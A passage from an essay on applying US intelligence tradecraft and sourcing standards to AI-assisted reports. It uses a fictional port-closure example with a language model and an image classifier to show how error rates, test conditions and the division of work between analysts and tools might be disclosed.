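A more indirect clue is that "50–50" assessments were less rigorous than the others in the Dutch training data that Manger and van der Weide analysed. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so analysts who avoid it at least have a chance of doing better.

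The 2016 assessment shows that compliance with the standards is separate from accuracy. The CIA's reviewers faulted the "aspired" judgment, but DiResta describes a large body of later evidence that Russian operatives promoted Trump and attacked his opponent. Some of this evidence comes from an investigation DiResta led, and all of it concerns the operatives' actions more directly than Putin's wishes. Still, it makes the judgment look right, even if the stated confidence was too high at the time. An analyst can also comply with the standards and be wrong, for example by describing a convincing liar's reports in full and still believing them.

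In a history for the National Intelligence University, Bishop (2024) calls the standards a necessary but insufficient condition for good intelligence. That is reasonable if "good" includes letting the customer see the risk of error. Disclosing a weakness may not make a judgment any less likely to be wrong, but a customer who knows about the weakness can wait for better evidence or prepare for both outcomes.

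ODNI could investigate whether reports with higher marks contain more accurate forecasts, because it has years of marks in its database and access to the reports. It would need to select forecasts specific enough to check, compare them with events, and adjust for how hard each question was. More reliable grading would reduce the number of reports needed. If the true correlation between a report's quality and the accuracy of its forecasts were 0.3, ODNI would need about 240 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one grader per report, but about 140 with three.

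## What would an AI-assisted report built on these rules contain?

In this fictional example, a wreck has kept Kelm, Norland's main grain port, closed since 9 February. On 8 April, a US official who is sending food aid asks whether the port will reopen by the end of the month. The analysts use an image classifier to search commercial satellite images for ships and a language model to summarise 212 press reports in Norlandic.

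### The report

> *The country, ports, sources and AI systems in this illustration are fictional.* The port of Kelm is likely to reopen to merchant ships by 30 April. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because the harbour authority has set a date for removing the wreck but missed its previous date by nine days. This is our first assessment of the closure. On 3 April the authority announced that salvage crews would remove the wreck by 20 April (note 1). We found no later date in 212 press reports, which a language model summarised (note 2). Satellite images from 1–7 April show 18 merchant ships waiting outside the harbour, up from five in the first week of March (note 3). An image classifier selected the images, and we checked them (note 4). We judge that the ships' owners expect the port to open soon. We have no survey of the seabed and assume that the wreck is the only obstacle.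 If cargo is also blocking the channel, Kelm is unlikely to reopen by 30 April. The main alternative is that the navy will keep the port after the crews leave, as it did for six weeks in 2019 (note 5). This is very unlikely, because the navy now has enough berths at Varn. A notice reserving berths for warships would make it more likely, and a call for harbour pilots to return to work would make it less likely. If Kelm stays closed, US food aid due on 2 May will have to go through Varn, which would take four more days.

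Notes 1, 3 and 5 would be ordinary citations of the announcement, the images and a newspaper. Notes 2 and 4 would cover the AI systems. A real endnote would also have security markings.

> 2\. On 8 April we used Lector 5.1, a commercial language model, to summarise 212 articles from 14 Norlandic news sites and list every date they gave for reopening. Record K-118 contains the prompt, the reply and the articles. In our test in March, Lector missed 12 of 200 dates in Norlandic news stories. Those stories all gave exact dates, so it may do worse with phrases such as "after the holiday". The developer has not disclosed how much Norlandic text it used in training.
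>
> 4\. On 8 April we ran Tern 3.2, an image classifier, on the 10,000 Kelm images with a detection threshold of 0.6. Record K-119 contains the results. In the developer's test on 2,000 summer images, half of them with ships, Tern flagged 90% of the images with ships and 5% of those without. Only about 1% of the Kelm images contain ships, so most of its alerts there are false. We opened all 585 images it flagged and found ships in 90. It probably missed about ten other images with ships. The developer trained Tern on images of 40 ports, not including Kelm.

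The analysts cite Lector only for the claim that no article gives a later date, because no single document can show that the others don't give one. The March test suggests that if an article gave a later date, Lector had about a 6% chance of missing it, and perhaps more if the wording was vague.

### Why does the descriptor need test conditions?

In the developer's test, 95% of Tern's alerts were right. That figure would be misleading at Kelm because so few of the images contain a ship, as in the search for Norland's landing ships. The table applies Tern's two error rates to 10,000 images in each case.

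| Images that contain ships | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the test | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| A tenth, as when Kelm was open | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| One in a hundred, as now | 90 | 495 | 15% |

A closed port is therefore one of the worst places to trust Tern's raw alerts. The alerts also distort the trend. When the port closed, the number of images with ships fell by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, but the number of alerts fell by only 57%, from 1,350 to 585. A customer who saw a chart of alerts would conclude that much traffic was still getting through.

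An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this. If every image were empty, Tern would flag 500 of the 10,000. Each image with a ship adds 0.85 of an alert on average, since Tern would flag it 90% of the time instead of 5%. Subtracting 500 from the 585 alerts and dividing by 0.85 gives 100, the correct number of images with ships.

However, this correction is reliable only if the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The developer tested Tern in summer, and floating ice might look like a small ship. If ice raised the rate to 5.5%, Tern would produce about 635 alerts, and the same calculation would give 158 images with ships instead of 100. For this reason, the analysts opened the flagged images themselves, and the descriptor should include the season.

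Checking the alerts does not reveal the ships that Tern missed. About ten of the 9,415 unflagged images contain ships, so a random sample of 500 would probably include one or none. The reader still depends on the developer's test for information about missed ships.

### Who did what?

The report needs two more short statements. The first explains the division of work:

> Lector summarised the press reports and drafted the sentences about the harbour authority. Tern selected satellite images. Analysts on the Norland desk wrote the rest, read every article cited and opened every image that Tern flagged. They chose "likely" before they saw Lector's draft. They removed the draft's claim that three newspapers had confirmed the date, because all three were quoting the authority. The head of the Norland desk is responsible for the judgment.

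McMahon points out that statements about AI's role are already common in academia. The University of Illinois Library says a good one includes the tool and version, the date and time, the tasks, the prompts and copies of the unedited output. Kelm's prompts and output are in the agency's records, so they don't take up space in the report. The library also asks for a brief summary of what the author used and why. The removed claim about three newspapers serves a similar purpose by giving the customer some evidence that the checking was real.

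FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, adds the useful requirement that an AI system indicate whether information comes from retrieved documents, its training or both. In the Kelm report, everything Lector contributed should come from the 212 articles. If a claim had come only from Lector's training, the analysts would have had to say so or cut it.

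The second statement is the source summary:

> This judgment depends mainly on one announcement by the harbour authority, which has an interest in reassuring shipowners. Fourteen articles repeat its date, but none has another source for it. The waiting ships are weaker evidence than they seem, because their owners have probably read the same announcement. We have no information from the salvage company. We used the two AI systems to help find and sort this evidence, not as additional sources.

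This may be the most valuable paragraph in the report, because an announcement, 14 articles and a satellite count may all go back to one official's guess, even though they look like three kinds of evidence.

### Which parts do the rules require?

The Kelm report uses public and commercial information, so ICS 206-01 applies as well as the two older directives.

| Element | Status | Can analysts supply it for a closed model? |
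|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term from the fixed scale | Required by ICD 203 | Yes |
| Reasons for confidence, main assumption, alternative | Expected by ICD 203, which uses "should" | Yes |
| Citation and descriptor for each source | Required by ICD 206 | Yes |
| AI tool's name, version, settings and performance | Required by ICS 206-01 | Partly, because the supplier may hide settings or change the model |
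| Origin of the training data | Required by ICS 206-01 | Only as far as the supplier discloses it |
| Test conditions, and how they differ from this use | Proposal | Yes, if the agency runs its own test |
| Notice that AI substantially influenced the product | Required by ICD 505, with exceptions | Yes |
| Note on who did what | Proposal | Yes |
| Source summary statement | Strongly encouraged by ICD 206 | Yes, for the documents the model retrieved |
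| Statement that the AI systems are not extra sources | Proposal | Yes |
| Training examples that shaped the answer | Proposal | No |

The proposals that analysts can carry out take little effort and address mistakes that a reader of the Kelm report could easily make. But current methods can't reliably identify the examples called for in the last row, even with full access to a large model, so a rule that required them would only encourage guesswork.

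*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, suggests treating an AI model much like a human source when nobody can fully explain its output, and judging it by its past performance and the context in which it operates. It also suggests having people spot-check randomly selected inputs and look for other sources that corroborate the output. This is a sensible fallback, and the March test of Lector is a small example of it. But past performance is a good guide only while the model and the task stay the same, so Lector's record with exact dates in news stories is weak evidence of how well it would summarise a salvage contract.

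### Does the design work outside government?

A shipping insurer could use most of the Kelm report as it stands. It would replace the paragraph on food aid with one on claims, and it would not need security markings.

Companies were adapting ICD 203 before language models became common. In February 2020, an ODNI office sponsored a one-day conference on the subject for American, British and Australian officials, academics and business people. According to the conference report, CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), participants agreed that the concepts behind ICD 203 apply in both government and the private sector, although working methods differ.

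One speaker's firm develops analytic standards for clients, including a bank, an oil company and a police intelligence centre. The speaker reported that companies accepted 80–90% of the proposed standards without changes. But in the one case described in detail, only half of the final 14 standards were unchanged. Analysts at the bank added one of their own, dropped one of ODNI's and amended six.

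The bank added a standard that analysts should include analysis only if it adds to the bottom line, and it replaced independence from politics with independence from business pressures. It dropped the standard on explaining how a judgment differs from earlier ones. That is a loss for anyone who wants to use AI, because a model's answer can change when the supplier updates it. A client who gets "likely" in April and "unlikely" in May needs to know whether the change reflects conditions at the port or a software update.

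Another speaker's company had six analysts covering the whole world. They took between four hours and seven days on each product, and colleagues reviewed every one. When the company bought analysis from outside vendors, it looked at how transparent their methods were but did not always have time to check the work. Its executives cared more about the bottom line than about alternative explanations. A team like this could write the Kelm judgment and its main assumption, but might well leave out the navy.

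The standards are also voluntary outside government, as a speaker at the conference noted, and nobody can enforce them. An insurer's client, for example, has no ombuds to complain to, and ODNI doesn't grade the report.

#### Later adopters

There is more advice on using these standards outside government than evidence that people follow it. The defence intelligence company Janes argues that its industry is obliged to show the same attention to tradecraft as the intelligence community, including by aligning with ICD 203 and ICD 206, but says the necessary trust and formal process are not yet evident. Janes sells intelligence to governments, so it has a commercial interest in looking compliant, but that also makes the admission more believable.

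Other firms have published guidance specific to AI. Feedly's *Responsible AI Integration Guidelines for CTI Teams* requires cyber threat analysts to read primary sources before finalising an assessment and to treat AI summaries as "assistive, not authoritative". It also requires key judgments to be traceable to verified sources. OSINT Combine's *Citing AI used in OSINT Workflows* covers when analysts should and should not cite AI in open-source work.

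The most direct use of ICD 203 is in prompts. Joohn Choe, who writes on Substack about open-source research by ordinary citizens, published one that tells a language model to act as an intelligence analyst and follow all nine tradecraft standards. The model must prefer search results to what it learned in training and work out how old its data is. *Joohn Choe's ICD 203 Prompt as the Only Published Analytical Rigor Framework* (2026), another entry from the personal website that logs its research runs, checks a claim that no other such prompt exists. It points out that the prompt used for its own run is a counterexample, since it combines ICD 203 with standards from medicine and climate science.

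A prompt like this can produce a report with the right headings, a likelihood term and a list of sources. The analysts at Kelm also opened the images and noticed that three newspapers were quoting one official. A prompt can't do that, so someone still has to check the report.

### How much work would it take?

Opening 585 images at ten seconds each takes about an hour and 40 minutes. That is reasonable for a judgment that affects a food shipment, but it would take two-fifths of one analyst's time on a four-hour product. The March test of Lector might take a day or two, but every report that uses the same version for similar work can share the result. Software can fill in the version, settings, date and record number, so the analyst only has to explain how this use differs from the test, which requires thought.

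CENTRA Technology records a proposal for matching the effort to the question. The customer and the analyst would each give an honest estimate, the customer of how much the answer matters, from curiosity to a major decision, and the analyst of how much work it would take. The person who would suffer from a wrong answer would set the priorities.

Pangea Research explains that ICS 206-01 also allows lighter sourcing for some products. A full assessment needs citations with descriptors. A daily media summary needs to identify its sources but can describe them in less detail, and an internal database needs only good record-keeping. Pangea Research suggests that companies use the same tiers.

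For a daily bulletin on Kelm, the analysts could open a random 100 of the 585 flagged images, which takes about 17 minutes. If 15 contained ships, the true total would probably be somewhere between 50 and 130. That is too rough to count the waiting ships but good enough to notice if the port had reopened. The bulletin might read:

> Kelm remains closed, and our judgment has not changed. Software flagged 585 satellite images this week. We checked 100 and found ships in 15. The software is unreliable when there are few ships, so the full count is uncertain.

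This takes four sentences and includes the most important warning, that somebody could later use the bulletin for a decision it was never meant to support. ICD 206 already requires analysts to complete the sourcing of an urgent report within 30 days. A similar rule could apply when a routine AI-assisted report becomes evidence for a major judgment.

### What can stay secret?

A supplier's trade secrets deserve less protection than a human source, whose life may be at risk, and an agency can often keep those secrets in its own records.

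The weaknesses of an AI system can also be sensitive because an adversary could exploit them. If Norland learned that Tern was poor at detecting ships among ice, it would know to hide its ships there. The customer needs this information, but the public version of the report should probably leave it out. A former ODNI official told Federal News Network that ICS 206-01 improves operational security because it clarifies when analysts must be explicit about a source and when they might prefer not to be.

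A workable compromise is to withhold the system's identity before withholding information about how well it performs. The statement "Commercial software selected these images, most of its alerts were false, and analysts checked them all" reveals no trade secret and gives Norland little help. An outside reader would also learn more from it than from the name "Tern 3.2."

### Would readers use the information?

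In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, fewer than half of the readers who had a link to the official probability table clicked on it. Readers are probably no more likely to look at an endnote about an image classifier.

The closest evidence on senior officials comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The study combined interviews and focus groups involving 30 people with an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to made-up results from a plausible classifier.

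The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and tested the models. The officials trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would use its results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

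This evidence is useful but limited. The officials knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful, and no comparison group received the same intelligence without the mention of AI. Two years of everyday experience with AI may also have changed their attitudes, as Hughes and colleagues expected.

Disclosing details about a tool could also lead decision-makers to give it more weight and neglect other sources, as one person interviewed for the study warned. For example, a customer impressed by Tern's 10,000 images might discount the harbour authority's missed deadline.

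Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a main text that makes sense to a reader with no technical knowledge and further details available on request. Officials should also be able to get a short briefing from an expert before a major decision that depends on AI. This seems right and clearly needed. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled to understand key terms and statistics.

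Their other idea, which is riskier, is for analysts to reduce a model's error rates and sourcing information to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the wording of the final judgment. It would be easier to read than an endnote, but it would mislead unless analysts recalculated it for each use, because Tern's alerts are right 95% of the time in one setting and 15% in another. Most participants also thought that a final product usually needs no detail about AI beyond the fact that it was used. For Kelm, that would leave out the fact that most of the alerts were false.

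A better test for what goes in the main text is whether an AI error would change the judgment. If Lector missed an article with a later date, the judgment about Kelm reopening in April might change, so the customer should see that the search relied on a model. A spelling checker's mistake would not change the judgment, so the main text can leave the checker out.

No published experiment appears to have compared how intelligence customers respond to the same report with and without a disclosure about AI. The Kelm report would be easy to adapt for one. Researchers could give officials a version with no mention of AI, one with only a notice that AI was used, or one with the full disclosure. Half of each group would get a report in which analysts had checked every alert, and half would get one in which they had checked none. Whether officials who read the full disclosure relied less on the unchecked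 count than on the checked one would matter more than whether disclosure lowered trust overall.
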